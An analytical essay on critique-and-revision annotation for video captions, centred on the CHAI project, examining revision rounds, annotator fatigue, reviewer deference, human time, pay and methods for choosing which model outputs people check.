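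CHAI's lead over Gemini on word overlap is therefore weak evidence that its captions are more accurate. The comparisons between kinds of critiques are more informative because the models compared all learned from CHAI's data. Full training also beat training on captions alone when GPT-4o judged the captions, by 24.1 to 14.5, but it was comparing them with the same references.

### How long people keep up detailed feedback

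Writing a constructive critique takes effort, and people may tire of it. Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, asked people to check one-sentence descriptions of up to 100 short video clips in 30 minutes. Half of the descriptions contained errors. The analysis covered 136 people, after the researchers excluded 13 whose feedback was poor. Each person used one of four forms of feedback:

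- answering yes or no to whether the description was correct
- selecting the wrong words
- replacing the wrong words
- writing free text, which could correct the description, add to it or replace it

Yes-or-no answers were quickest, followed by selecting words. Replacing words and writing free text took longest, with no clear difference between them overall. People got faster with all four forms, mostly after the first 25 clips.

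To measure quality, the researchers divided each description into parts, such as the subject, action, object and place, and calculated the share that a person had handled correctly. Yes-or-no answers scored 1 or 0. Free text had the highest average score for the first 75 clips, but over the last 25 it fell below both selecting words and replacing words. People also began to write free text faster than they replaced words. Shahriari and colleagues suspect fatigue or loss of focus. Free text had a scoring advantage because people could earn extra credit for adding accurate details, so its score may have fallen partly because they stopped adding them, rather than because they missed more errors.

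The participants had a median age of 20 and received course credit whether or not their feedback improved a model. CHAI's annotators earn bonuses for accuracy, so they have more reason to concentrate, but they have to do so for much longer than half an hour. The free text was often just a corrected sentence, so the study is better evidence about the effort of writing in general than about critiques.

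In a second experiment, Shahriari and colleagues trained two video models on the feedback and tested whether the models could identify accurate descriptions.

| Feedback used | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Selected words | 80% | 57% |
| Replaced words | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

The two forms of feedback that include a fix did best, as CHAI's results would predict. Yet yes-or-no answers did nearly as well as replaced words and took much less time, so detailed feedback is not automatically the better choice. The experiment is also very small, with 80 clips for training, ten for choosing settings and ten for testing. In addition, the prompt contained the person's feedback as well as the description, so when the feedback called the description wrong, the model could answer "no" without considering the video. The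 scores may therefore reflect how well the models used that feedback rather than how much they had learned about judging video.

Shahriari and colleagues also used a language model to expand the shorter feedback into full sentences. For Video-LLaVA, this raised accuracy from 68% to 82% when the feedback consisted of replaced words. When it consisted of yes-or-no answers, accuracy fell from 65% to 26%, because the feedback indicated only that something was wrong and the language model had to guess what. A model can't reliably supply a fix that the person left out, though it can improve the wording of a correction.

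### When feedback improves a revision

Feedback on text seems to help most when the task is hard. Wang and colleagues trained two models to edit chatbot responses, using the same human edits for both but including the feedback that had prompted those edits for only one. During testing, the feedback came from another model, trained to imitate the human annotators.

On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the original responses scored 85.0. Editing with feedback raised the score to 86.4, and editing without it lowered the score to 84.5. On AlpacaEval, which has easier requests, the original responses scored 57.6, and editing raised the score to 64.4 with feedback and 67.4 without it. An editor can probably see how to improve a simple answer but needs more guidance on a difficult one. The Arena Hard differences are small, however, because each score has a margin of error of about 1.5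 points.

Here too, many of the model's comments described how good a response was without suggesting any improvement. Of the three comments normally passed to the editing model, only about two were usable. The researchers generated more comments and favoured those containing words such as "however", "lack" and "improve". Increasing the number of usable comments from about two to 16 raised the Arena Hard score from 87.0 to 89.0.

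Automated critiques can be more useful than human ones. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) revised websites that AI models had built and measured how many tasks could be completed on them. For one model's websites, completion rose from 81% to 83% with written human feedback and to 86% with either of two kinds of automated critique. For the other model's websites, which started at 94%, human feedback did not improve completion. The test was small, with 37 websites per model, but it measured whether the revised websites worked, which word overlap cannot do.

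Even a good critique is useless if the model doesn't act on it. The first version of the editing model that Wang and colleagues trained left about 30% of responses unchanged, even though the feedback pointed out clear problems. It had learned from human edits that kept most of the original text, so copying the whole response was an easy way to come close to matching them. The model stopped doing this after the researchers trained it to prefer edits that followed the feedback over unchanged copies.

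## How many rounds of revision are needed?

In CHAI, one round is usually enough. Cen and colleagues report that 95% of samples had an accurate caption after one cycle of critique and revision, and the other 5% needed "a second reviewer pass". They also give the average number of rounds for each aspect, shown here next to the average rating of the drafts.

| Aspect | Average rounds | Draft rating, out of 5 |
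|---|---|---|
| Subject | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Scene | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Motion | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Spatial | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Camera | 1.0 | 4.4 |

Worse drafts took more rounds, as one would expect. If no spatial caption took more than two rounds, about 40% of them took two.

That is hard to reconcile with the 95% figure. If 95% of captions took one round and 5% took two, the average would be 1.05, but the five averages in the table have a mean of 1.16. Rounding can't explain the gap, because it could lower the mean only to about 1.11. If "samples" means whole videos, the mismatch is larger, since any of a video's five captions could need another round.

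The two figures probably count different things. An annotator can rewrite a critique and generate a new revision several times before submitting, and the averages may include all those attempts. The 5% may include only captions that a reviewer rejected and redid. If annotators took a second round on 11% of captions and reviewers added one on 5%, the average would be 1.16. This is a guess, because Cen and colleagues don't define either count. It would also be a little surprising if reviewers redid only 5% of captions, given how much better the model did when trained on reviewed work.

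On either count, a caption is finished when the project's own people find nothing more to correct. The researchers and their best annotators rated the finished captions 5.0 out of 5 on every aspect, but a 5 means that no changes are needed, which is also the condition for finishing. The number of rounds therefore measures when people stopped finding errors, and some errors may have remained.

### Why the first round does most of the work

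A simple model helps here. Suppose a caption has *e* errors, and each round removes a share *p* of them and adds *r* new ones. The number left after the round is:

e(next) = (1 − p)e + r

Suppose a draft has five errors, and each round of revision removes 80% of the errors present (*p* = 0.8) and has a 10% chance of adding a new one (*r* = 0.1). The draft has 1.1 errors on average after one round, 0.32 after two and 0.16 after three. The first round lowers the average by almost four errors, and the third by less than a fifth of one. With more rounds, the average levels off at *r*/*p*, or 0.125, where each round adds as many errors as it removes.

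This assumes that people can eventually catch every error, but they may not if the annotator and the reviewer share a blind spot. For example, both might mistake a forward-moving camera for a zoom. The table shows what happens if one of the five errors is of this kind.

| | People can catch all five errors | People can catch only four |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 5 | 5 |
| After one round | 1.1 | 1.9 |
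| After two rounds | 0.32 | 1.28 |
| After three rounds | 0.16 | 1.16 |

The annotator and reviewer can't tell which column applies to them, because in both cases they find fewer errors each round. Extra rounds with the same people remove almost none of the remaining error, though someone with different training might catch it at once.

The share *p* is the fraction of errors that the annotator's critique covers, multiplied by the fraction of those that the model then fixes. If the critique covers 85% of the errors and the model fixes 94% of those, *p* is about 0.8.

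By this standard, finishing 95% of captions in one round is a very good result. If *p* is 0.8 and errors are independent, a round would remove all five errors from only 33% of drafts. Removing all five from 95% of drafts would require a *p* of 0.99. Many of CHAI's drafts probably had fewer than five errors, but even with two per draft, *p* would have to be above 0.97. Either the annotators and the model were extremely thorough, or some errors survived in captions that everybody considered finished.

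### How much of a critique the model applies

Models fix most of the issues people point out. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions that a model made with and without outside feedback. On 1,000 naturalistic examples, a large model resolved 89% of issues with feedback and 70% without it, while a small model resolved 53% with feedback and 26% without it. On 2,000 synthetic examples, built by corrupting material in four ways, the large model resolved 95.6% with feedback and the small one 77.9%.

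These figures cover a single revision. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated revision by giving 34 models 1,000 difficult problems in fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem came with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions for marking the answer. After each attempt, the model was told which items it had failed, then tried again. The table shows the percentage of answers that satisfied the whole checklist.

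| Model | First answer | One revision | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 81.7 | 94.3 | 97.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 76.9 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 15.9 | 21.2 | 26.4 | 30.1 |

Here too the first revision produced most of the improvement, but later rounds helped less than the simple model predicts. Claude's first revision cut the number of failing answers by about 77%, and its fourth cut the number still failing by about 43%. For GPT-5, the reduction fell from 51% to 9%. So *p* isn't constant. Each round helps less because the errors that remain tend to be harder for the model to fix.

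The feedback in this test was also unusually complete. Another model, GPT-4.1, marked every item on the checklist, so the feedback covered every failure the test could detect. A human annotator has no such checklist. When Lee and colleagues based the feedback on only half of the checklist, models corrected the problems the feedback mentioned but struggled with the others. An incomplete critique of a caption is therefore likely to require another round of revision.

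Sometimes a model fails to improve even when the feedback is excellent. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), the feedback came from a model that could see nearly complete correct answers. The models receiving it still levelled off below the accuracy they should have reached. Most of the persistent errors occurred because the models failed to use the feedback, rather than because the feedback was faulty. The researchers ruled out overconfidence and familiarity with the data as causes.

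Caption corrections should be easier to apply than corrections to a legal essay or a proof, which may require the model to reason through the work again. A model told "left hand, not right" only has to change a word. The tests also used models from 2025, and newer ones may follow feedback better. But the results suggest that if a model ignores part of a critique twice, the annotator should reword it instead of repeating it.

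### Changes that nobody asked for

A revision can also change details that the critique doesn't mention. In CHAI's ice-rink example, the draft described three skaters instead of four, and the first skater wore leggings with "two thin white vertical stripes" on each leg. The finished caption describes three stripes, although the published critique doesn't mention the number of stripes on this skater's leggings.

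The extra stripe may have come from elsewhere in the draft, which gave the third skater three stripes and a top like the first skater's. The annotator wrote that the third skater's leggings had no stripes, and the model may have removed them and moved the number to the first skater. The annotator may also have noticed the mistake and corrected it in a version of the critique that Cen and colleagues didn't publish. It's impossible to tell from the texts alone which number is right. Either way, training a model on this example would teach it to change the number of stripes for no stated reason.

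The same revision dropped the detail that the doorway was on the right. A caption about a diving competition lost a similar detail. The draft placed the diver "in the center-right of the frame", and the annotator objected only that she was in the foreground, not the middle ground. The model corrected this but deleted her left-to-right position, even though a spatial caption is supposed to cover position in the frame.

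Some unrequested changes are reasonable. When an annotator mentioned that a soccer clip was a 2D video, the revised caption also described the player as an anime character. The inference is sensible, but the annotator still has to check it against the clip.

These examples show that *r* is above zero, but not how large it is. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this kind of damage in much longer documents. They gave models pairs of instructions that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merging them again. If the model makes no mistakes, the final document should match the original. They repeated this with different pairs until each model had made 20 edits.

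| Model | Match after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

A few serious errors caused the damage, rather than many slight ones. Letting models use tools to edit the files didn't help in the four cases Laban and colleagues tested. In most of these cases, the model had to reorganise a document of several thousand words, and nobody checked it between edits. CHAI's captions are much shorter, the requested changes are small, and a person reads every revision. The risk per round must be far lower for captions, but it rises with the length of the text and the number of rounds.

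This is a good reason to collect all the corrections in one critique instead of sending them one at a time. Software that highlights every difference between the draft and the revision would also help, because an annotator rereading the ice-rink caption could easily miss the change from "two" to "three".

### What a second reader adds

A second reviewer may catch errors that fall in an annotator's blind spot, but it is difficult to tell how much this helps. In CaptionBench, Khedia and colleagues found that the quality-control reviewers changed only 20 of the annotators' 1,143 verdicts on whether an overview of the clip was correct. The reviewers rejected 16 overviews that the annotator had accepted and accepted four that the annotator had rejected. They also changed 119 of 4,688 verdicts on descriptions of shorter segments.

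One explanation is that the annotators were right almost every time, so there was little to change. The other is that the reviewers deferred to them. The reviewers could see the annotators' verdicts and corrections, and approving finished work takes less effort than rechecking the clip from the beginning. The numbers would look the same in both cases. The annotators probably did miss some errors, because annotators recorded more errors of every kind when they read in shorter segments.

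Two people reviewing separately would provide much better evidence of how many errors remain. Suppose reader A finds eight errors in a batch of captions and reader B finds six, with four errors found by both. B found half of the errors A found, so B probably finds about half of all errors, which means there are about 12. Together they found ten, leaving about two that both missed. If the readers tend to miss the same kinds of errors, this estimate will be too low, but it is still more informative than a second reader's approval. Another option is to plant known errors in finished captions and count how many the reviewer catches.

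CHAI's bonuses give its reviewers a reason not to defer, but Cen and colleagues do not report how many errors the reviewers found.

### Three people, one after another

Passing a description from person to person predates CHAI. For *DOCCI*, a 2024 collection of image descriptions written entirely by people, annotators listed the important details, wrote a draft, and then expanded it. *DOCCI* explains that the last stage was necessary because the first draft often left out key details. This is unsurprising, since omissions are harder to notice than wrong words.

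*ImageInWords* (Garg, Burns and colleagues, 2024) had up to three people work in turn on a description of each image. The first started from a model's draft and did most of the writing. The others corrected and added to it without knowing which of the earlier texts came from a person and which from a model. The researchers hoped this would stop them from favouring the model's version. Compared with having three people write separate descriptions, working in turn produced a single description that was 20% longer and took 30% less time.

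Garg and colleagues also reduced the number of rounds when the similarity between consecutive versions reached 0.8. They measured similarity by dividing the number of short word sequences that the two versions shared by the number that appeared in either. At first, reaching 0.8 took three rounds, but later the first two versions were already similar enough. The researchers think the annotators had learned from reading each other's work.

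Stopping when two successive versions are similar is practical, but it measures agreement rather than accuracy. The versions can also be similar because the second person is tired or makes the same mistake as the first. The instructions made uncorrected mistakes more likely, because they told annotators to concentrate on adding details and remove only obvious errors. People who learn from each other can also pick up each other's bad habits.

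The finished descriptions were good, though. On 100 images from *DOCCI*, judges found the ImageInWords description more comprehensive in 52% of cases and the original DOCCI description more comprehensive in 10%. They found fewer invented details in the ImageInWords description in 47% of cases and in the original in 12%. The successive readers may partly explain these results, but the ImageInWords annotators also had model drafts and separate descriptions of each object.

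### When a model revises alone

If rounds of revision are useful, letting the model do them without a person would be cheaper. Cen and colleagues tried this with models trained on CHAI's data. In one version, the model wrote a caption, then criticised and revised it in up to 16 successive rounds. In another, it wrote 16 fresh captions and a trained scoring model picked the best. They also tried making 16 separate revisions of a single caption and picking the best. The scores measure word overlap with the human-approved captions.

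| Method | 1 attempt | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the same caption repeatedly | 16.4 | 17.5 | 17.8 | 18.0 |
| Choose the best of several revisions of one caption | 16.2 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 21.2 |
| Choose the best of several fresh captions | 17.1 | 20.4 | 22.8 | 25.1 |

Repeated revision achieved very little, although it took more compute than writing fresh captions. By the researchers' accounting, 16 rounds of revision took as much compute as generating 33 texts, while 16 fresh captions took the compute of 16 texts plus 16 scores, which need much less. Part of the fresh captions' advantage came from using a scoring model to choose the best one. But the scoring model also chose among the 16 revisions of one caption, and they still did worse than fresh captions. A revision tends to keep its draft's mistakes, which a new attempt has a chance of avoiding.

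The size of the advantage is uncertain, because the scoring model may have favoured captions that were worded like the references.

Lee and colleagues saw the same lack of progress when models had to revise their answers without feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied the whole checklist on 29.5% of problems at first and on 31.3% after four revisions. When the researchers showed it the checklist, without explaining how to fix anything, it reached 75.8%. The model could make many of the corrections but couldn't identify where they were needed. In critique-and-revision, the annotator provides that information, which is why one round with a person can achieve more than 16 rounds without one.

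The two approaches could also work together. A model could write several drafts and a scoring model could choose the best before the annotator reads anything, which should leave fewer errors for the critique to cover. Cen and colleagues did not test whether this would reduce the number of rounds their annotators needed.

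## How much human time does it take, and where does it go?

In CHAI, critique and revision took about 15 minutes per video, counting all five captions. Untrained workers in the project's pilot study also took about 15 minutes per video to write a description from scratch. Cen and colleagues say that their method moved people's effort from writing to checking and produced much better captions, but they don't claim that it used less human time than the pilot.

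| | Untrained workers, from scratch | CHAI drafts | CHAI finished captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per video | About 15 | Labelling time, not reported | About 15, apparently without labelling |
| Words per video | 110 | 395 | 405 |
| Average rating, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

The middle column shows that the extra length came from the model. The drafts already had 395 words before anyone critiqued them, and the annotators' corrections made the text more accurate but added only about ten words. CHAI's almost fourfold advantage in words per minute therefore doesn't mean that its annotators were almost four times as productive.

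### What the pilot can't separate

The two groups differed in much more than their workflow. CHAI's annotators had experience in fields such as filmmaking and motion design, months of training and a detailed specification. They started from drafts based on expert labels, and a second person checked their work. The untrained workers had none of this. Any of these advantages could have improved the captions, and the pilot can't show how much each contributed.

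The ratings also favour CHAI. The raters were the project's own best annotators, who judged a little over 20 captions from each source. They knew the specification well enough to notice a misused film term, but they were grading their own project's work against its own standard. A finished CHAI caption is more or less a 5 by definition, as the previous section explained.

A better test would give the same trained people the same specification and have them caption some clips from scratch, some by direct editing and some by critique-and-revision. Nobody has reported results for trained people writing from scratch. At the untrained workers' pace, a 405-word description would take 55 minutes, which suggests that critique-and-revision could save trained people a lot of time. But they might write faster than that because they know the vocabulary, or slower because they know how much there is to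 check.

Direct editing is the more serious alternative, because it also starts from a draft. Cen and colleagues say their approach is more accurate and efficient than editing captions by hand, and refer to a user study in an appendix. The appendix rates captions from other projects but doesn't report a trial of direct editing or how long editing takes, and their project page doesn't give these figures either. The nearest evidence is the rating of 4.0 for PE-Video's hand-edited captions, but those describe different videos and average only about 50 words.

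Direct editing could well be faster for some corrections. In the water-balloon example, the annotator wrote nearly 140 words of critique, but the finished caption contains only about 30 words that weren't in the draft. An editor could have typed those 30 words and deleted the mistakes. The extra typing takes time, but it may be worthwhile because the critique is itself useful as training data.

### Where the 15 minutes go

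Cen and colleagues recorded the time and the length of the critique for each aspect. Dividing the minutes by the average number of rounds gives a rough time per round.

| Aspect | Minutes per video | Words of critique | Minutes per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 3 | 48 | 2.7 |
| Scene | 3 | 46 | 2.7 |
| Motion | 2 | 38 | 1.7 |
| Spatial | 5 | 63 | 3.6 |
| Camera | 2 | 27 | 2.0 |
| All five | 15 | 222 | |

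Spatial captions account for a third of the human time. They are the longest captions, they start from the worst drafts and they need the most rounds. Each round also takes longer than a round for any other aspect, so the number of rounds explains only part of the extra time.

Part of the difficulty is that "left" in a draft can mean a person's own left or the left of the picture, as in the water-balloon caption. Cen and colleagues find that models often confuse the two. An annotator has to work out which one the draft means, check the position against the clip, and write an unambiguous correction for the model. Annotators also have to check sizes and distances, which may change during the shot.

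Camera captions take only two minutes, not counting the labelling their drafts depend on. Cen and colleagues don't report how long the labelling takes or whether the 15 minutes include the reviewer's work.

The critiques for one video add up to about 222 words, twice as many as the untrained workers wrote. People therefore still have to write under this method, which the project page summarises as "AI writes. Humans critique". Critiques are easier to write than captions because nobody needs to organise the sentences into a description or polish them, and they are shorter than a complete set of captions, which is 405 words.

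If an annotator types 40 words a minute and reads 240, typing the critiques would take about five and a half minutes, and reading the drafts and revisions once would take a little over three. That leaves about six minutes for watching the clips, deciding what is wrong and waiting for the model. These speeds are assumptions, not measurements from CHAI, but if they are roughly right, faster ways of entering corrections, such as dictation, could save a useful amount of time.

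### Six hundred applicants, eight reviewers

The 15 minutes also depend on work that people did before captioning began. A core team of 30 filmmakers, designers and other creators met the researchers every week for a year to develop the specification. More than 100 others asked questions and commented on definitions. The core team also wrote reference captions for new annotators to learn from.

More than 600 people applied to become annotators. They studied the training materials and took up to six rounds of multiple-choice exams, covering over 150 videos. Most professionals reached 80–90% accuracy within two or three exams, but the project required more than 90% and removed anyone who fell short after three attempts at a section.

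About 100 applicants passed the screening. Roughly 50 people labelled primitives, 20 of them later wrote critiques, and eight of those became reviewers. To move from labelling to captioning, people had to build a strong record over more than 300 labelled videos. They then practised on 100 captions that the researchers had already checked, comparing their critiques with the experts' versions.

These numbers are approximate and vary within the paper. One passage has about 100 people passing the screening, while another has about 50 passing all the exams. Training lasts a month in one passage and 1.5 to 3 months in another. A few people without professional film experience also qualified, including some of the researchers, but they needed more than three months.

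The project pays by the set, which is ten videos or 50 captions. Base pay is $30 for an annotator and $15 for a reviewer, adjusted for the annotator's accuracy.

| Accuracy on the annotator's weakest task | Annotator earns | Reviewer earns |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | $35 | $15 |
| Between 70% and 90% | $30 | $20 |
| 70% or less | $25 | $25 |
| 50% or less | $20 | $30 |
| 30% or less | $15 | $35 |

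Each row adds up to $50, so every dollar the annotator loses goes to the reviewer. Captioning and reviewing therefore cost a fixed $5 per video, or about $20,000 for 4,000 videos. This split also puts the annotator and reviewer in direct competition. To discourage unfair corrections, reviewers have to redo a batch if a manager finds major problems, and the project suspends them after three such incidents.

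At 15 minutes per video, a set takes two and a half hours, so an annotator would earn $14 an hour with the bonus, $12 without it and as little as $6 for very inaccurate work. That is low pay for people with professional experience, at least in the United States, where some of them live. Another project might have to pay more to keep similar annotators.

### What 4,000 videos cost in hours

At 15 minutes each, captioning 4,000 videos takes 1,000 hours. Cen and colleagues say that training cost more than annotation and was the main reason they stopped at about 4,000 videos. They don't report training hours, but the annotators worked part time. If they trained for ten hours a week, the 1.5 to 3 months of training would come to about 65 to 130 hours per person.

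The table adds rough estimates for other work.

| Work | Estimated hours | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings about the specification | 1,500 | 30 people meet for an hour a week for 50 weeks |
| Training | 1,300–6,500 | Between 20 and 50 people train for 65–130 hours each |
| Captioning | 1,000 | 15 minutes for each of 4,000 videos |
| Reviewing | 500 | Reviewing takes half as long as captioning, in line with base pay |
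| Exams and labelling | Unknown | |

The known and estimated items add up to between 4,300 and 9,500 hours, or roughly one to two and a half hours per video. The training estimate is the most uncertain. If only the 20 captioners needed training and they spent five hours a week on it for 1.5 months, it would still add about 650 hours, or ten minutes per video.

If the 20 captioners split the videos evenly, each would caption 200, which would take about 50 hours. Under the ten-hour assumption, each would have spent more time than that learning the job.

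If the same people captioned 40,000 videos instead of 4,000, the specification and training would add only 4 to 12 minutes per video instead of 42 to 120, while captioning and reviewing would still take about 22 minutes. This initial time therefore matters a great deal when working out whether a draft saves time overall. It may also recur, because annotators leave and new kinds of video require new rules.

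The untrained workers needed almost none of this preparation, so even with equal times per video, CHAI almost certainly took more human time overall at this scale. It was still a sensible choice if the alternative was captions that confused a zoom with a moving camera, since hiring more untrained workers wouldn't have fixed those errors.

Cen and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the time it takes to train annotators, though they haven't tested either. Models that write good critiques could help new annotators learn faster, and annotators might transfer their skills from one task to a related one.

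### A trial with the same people in both conditions

Other researchers have compared people working with and without a model's suggestions, although the suggestions were not written critiques. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo had 18 volunteers label events in surveillance-style videos for *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), later presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. The volunteers marked when each event began and ended, chose a category for it and decided whether it was normal or abnormal.

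Each volunteer labelled five videos from scratch and five with suggestions from a model, and never saw the same video twice. There were 180 sessions across 30 videos. The researchers varied the order of the conditions, so practice shouldn't have favoured either one. The same people worked both ways, so differences in skill don't distort the comparison as they do in CHAI's pilot.

With suggestions, the average time fell from 190 seconds to 146, a reduction of 23% (margin of error 12% to 33%). Thirteen of the 18 volunteers were faster with suggestions, and the median volunteer saved 35%. The average saving was smaller partly because some people got slower.

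The volunteers saved time even though they changed most of what the model suggested:

- They accepted 24% of the suggested events unchanged.
- They moved the start or end of 65%.
- They changed the category or the normal/abnormal label of 50%.
- They split or merged 57%.

These figures overlap, since one event could need several changes. Volunteers said the suggestions mainly saved them from deciding how to divide up the video. A draft can evidently help by providing a structure, even if many details are wrong. But nobody deleted a suggestion, so volunteers may also have found it hard to depart from that structure.

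Gutiérrez and colleagues had no independent answer key, so they couldn't tell whether the faster work was equally accurate. They compared each person's labels with the combined answers of six people, including that person. Agreement was almost the same in both conditions, but this is little evidence of accuracy. Volunteers who saw suggestions placed the boundaries of events more uniformly, which may reflect anchoring, but their choice of categories varied about as much as it did without suggestions.

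This is decent evidence that a draft can save time on a short labelling task, but weaker evidence about captions, because moving the boundary of an event takes a second or two, while explaining a mistake in a sentence takes much longer. The study tested direct editing, so it can't show whether critiques would have saved as much time.

### A 30% saving that may be partly simulated

Krishna, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GAZE*, report a similar saving for much longer videos. GAZE, a system from the data-services company Centific, uses several models to find faces, private information, nudity, people who may be children, activity and empty stretches in a recording. Reviewers go straight to the flagged parts and accept, adjust or reject the suggested action, such as blurring a face or muting a name.

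Krishna and colleagues report that this reduced human time by 28–32% for videos of one to eight hours. An hour of video took 43 minutes, which they compare with the video's 60-minute running time rather than with a measurement of people doing the same job without help. A person looking for private information without help might take longer than an hour by pausing and rewinding, or less by playing empty stretches at high speed.

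It is also unclear how much of the trial involved real reviewers. Krishna and colleagues say they measured reviewers' time from software logs, but don't say how many reviewers took part. Some of what they describe sounds like settings in a simulation, including pauses of 15 to 20 seconds added to imitate real conditions, and a 1% probability and one-minute penalty for sensitive content.

The paper's breakdown of the savings strengthens this impression. It estimates that reliable file conversion saves 5% of review time, shorter clips 10%, skipping empty footage 8%, and flagging sensitive content 12%. Applied one after another, these savings leave 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.88, or 69%, of the original time. That is a saving of 31%, the same figure Krishna and colleagues give for their system. They may have measured this figure independently, but it looks more like a calculation.

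The GAZE results for 15-minute clips are contradictory. One section reports that the system saved no time and may have slowed the work slightly, because false alarms and pauses cancelled out the benefit. The next section reports an average saving of five minutes, or about 33%. The GAZE figures are better treated as a projection until someone publishes a trial with a stated number of reviewers and a measured baseline.

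### Sending experts the cases that models disagree about

GAZE is meant to save time by letting people skip footage, while CHAI's annotators check every caption. If most of a model's output is already correct, choosing what to check could save more time than making each check faster, but it requires some way to guess where the mistakes are.

One method is to ask several models and look for disagreement. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tried this on transcripts of mathematics tutoring. Two education experts had written a codebook, a specification that defines 29 things a tutor might do. Six models from different companies used an early version to label 6,595 remarks by tutors. The researchers then measured the disagreement about each remark:

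D = −Σ *p* log₂(*p*) / log₂(*n*)

Here *n* is the number of models and *p* is the share that chose a particular label. The sum covers every label that at least one model chose. D is 0 if all six models choose the same label and 1 if they choose six different labels. It depends on how many labels the models choose as well as how evenly the votes are divided, so a three–three split between two labels scores 0.39, while a vote of four to one to one scores 0.48.

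The experts used the disputed remarks to improve the codebook in three ways, and a model either turned their input into a new version or proposed one for them to edit. The researchers judged each version by how often the six models' combined labels matched the experts' labels on 4,032 other remarks.

| How the codebook changed | Hours per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the early version | 0 | 53.4% |
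| A model revised it alone | 0 | 53.1% |
| Experts accepted, rejected or edited the model's revisions | 0.9 | 52.0% or 53.7% |
| Experts answered the model's questions | 3.0 | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed remarks and explained their choices | 2.8 | 64.9% |
| Experts developed it over six months | About 300 | 57.8% |

Checking the model's revisions took the least time but achieved almost nothing. The model had to guess which label was right in each disputed case, and its proposals gave the experts little opportunity to explain the distinctions they were making. The experts were much more useful when they judged the remarks themselves, without seeing the models' answers, and left the model to write the rules. As in critique-and-revision, people gave judgements and reasons and the model wrote the text, but here no draft influenced what the experts thought.

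The comparison between three hours and 300 overstates the time saved. He et al. tested the quick methods after the same two experts had spent six months on the project, and a new team without that experience couldn't expect three hours to replace those six months. The 300 hours also included labelling thousands of remarks, and the experts estimated the figure from memory.

The three quick methods weren't perfectly matched either. The experts always did them in the same order, with the most successful one last. That method allowed the model to revise 24 labels, while the experts who checked revisions reviewed only 12. All three methods also relied on disputed cases, so the study can't show how much the experts would have achieved with remarks chosen at random. That comparison would be needed to judge the value of selecting disputed ones.

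Disagreement did at least indicate which cases were difficult. In a separate check on 825 remarks, the majority label from three models was less accurate when they disagreed more. But if all the models make the same mistake, their disagreement D is 0 and no expert sees the case. This could be a problem for captions, where models share a tendency to confuse left and right.

The most promising use of models in CHAI may be in helping to write the specification, which took a year. Researchers could use disagreements between models to find definitions that need attention. People who know camera terms such as "dolly zoom" would still have to make the final decisions.

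### Sending people the likeliest errors

*ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, Annotation with Critical Thinking (ACT). One model labels every item, a second estimates the probability that each label is wrong, and people review the items with the highest estimates until the budget runs out.

Lin and colleagues tested ACT on six collections of images, short texts and medical questions. People reviewed between 10% and 34% of the items, so the researchers estimated that ACT cut the cost of human work by roughly 70–90%. They then trained smaller models on the resulting labels. These models were 0.1 to 3.3 percentage points less accurate than models trained entirely on human labels. When people reviewed none of the first model's labels, the gap was 2.9 to 10.2 points.

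Part of this success came from adjusting the training. A model learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly its answers match the labels. For each item, Lin and colleagues used:

loss = M + (H − M) × R/π

M is the loss calculated from the machine's label and H is the loss from the human label. R is 1 if a person reviewed the item and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of choosing that item for review. If a person reviewed an item that had a 20% chance of review, the correction counts five times, to represent similar items that nobody checked. On average, this gives the same loss as having people label everything.

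Results can vary widely around the average. When the budget is small, π may be tiny, and a few corrections then count hundreds of times. On a collection of car photographs, choosing items in simple proportion to their estimated error produced a model that was only 11.5% accurate. Choosing mostly the highest-risk items raised accuracy to 86.2%, close to the 87.9% for human labels. A strict cut-off performed almost as well, but items below it are never reviewed, so if the second model is confidently wrong about one of them, the mistake is not corrected.

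The claimed saving is also somewhat optimistic. Lin and colleagues set the review budget equal to the first model's error rate, which they knew because the collections came with correct answers. A team with new data would have to estimate that rate, and would need a larger budget to catch every error unless the second model identified errors perfectly. The share of items skipped also equals the share of time saved only if every item takes the same time to review. The suspicious items are probably harder, so skipping 90% of the items may save less than 90% of the hours.

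### How much could CHAI skip?

Lin and colleagues tested only tasks with short, fixed answers, where many of the model's answers were completely correct. A long caption is more likely to contain an error. If a video's five drafts contain 20 sentences in total, and each sentence has a 95% chance of being correct independently of the others, only 36% of videos will have no errors. Selecting whole videos for review would save little time, because most would need correction.

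It would be better to decide separately for each of the five captions whether to skip it. Cen and colleagues don't report how many drafts needed no changes, but we can guess from their ratings. If the drafts that needed changes scored 3 on average, about 70% of camera drafts but only 15% of spatial drafts would have to be perfect to produce the reported averages. Annotators who knew exactly which drafts to skip could then save about five of their 15 minutes. The real saving would be smaller, because perfect drafts presumably take less time to check than the others, and no model can identify them all.

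In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues propose dividing the work by ability instead of by the chance of error. Their method would predict whether a person or an AI system is likely to judge each item better, and combine their separate judgements accordingly. In CHAI, this could mean relying more on models for checking spelling and word choice, and more on people for telling left from right.

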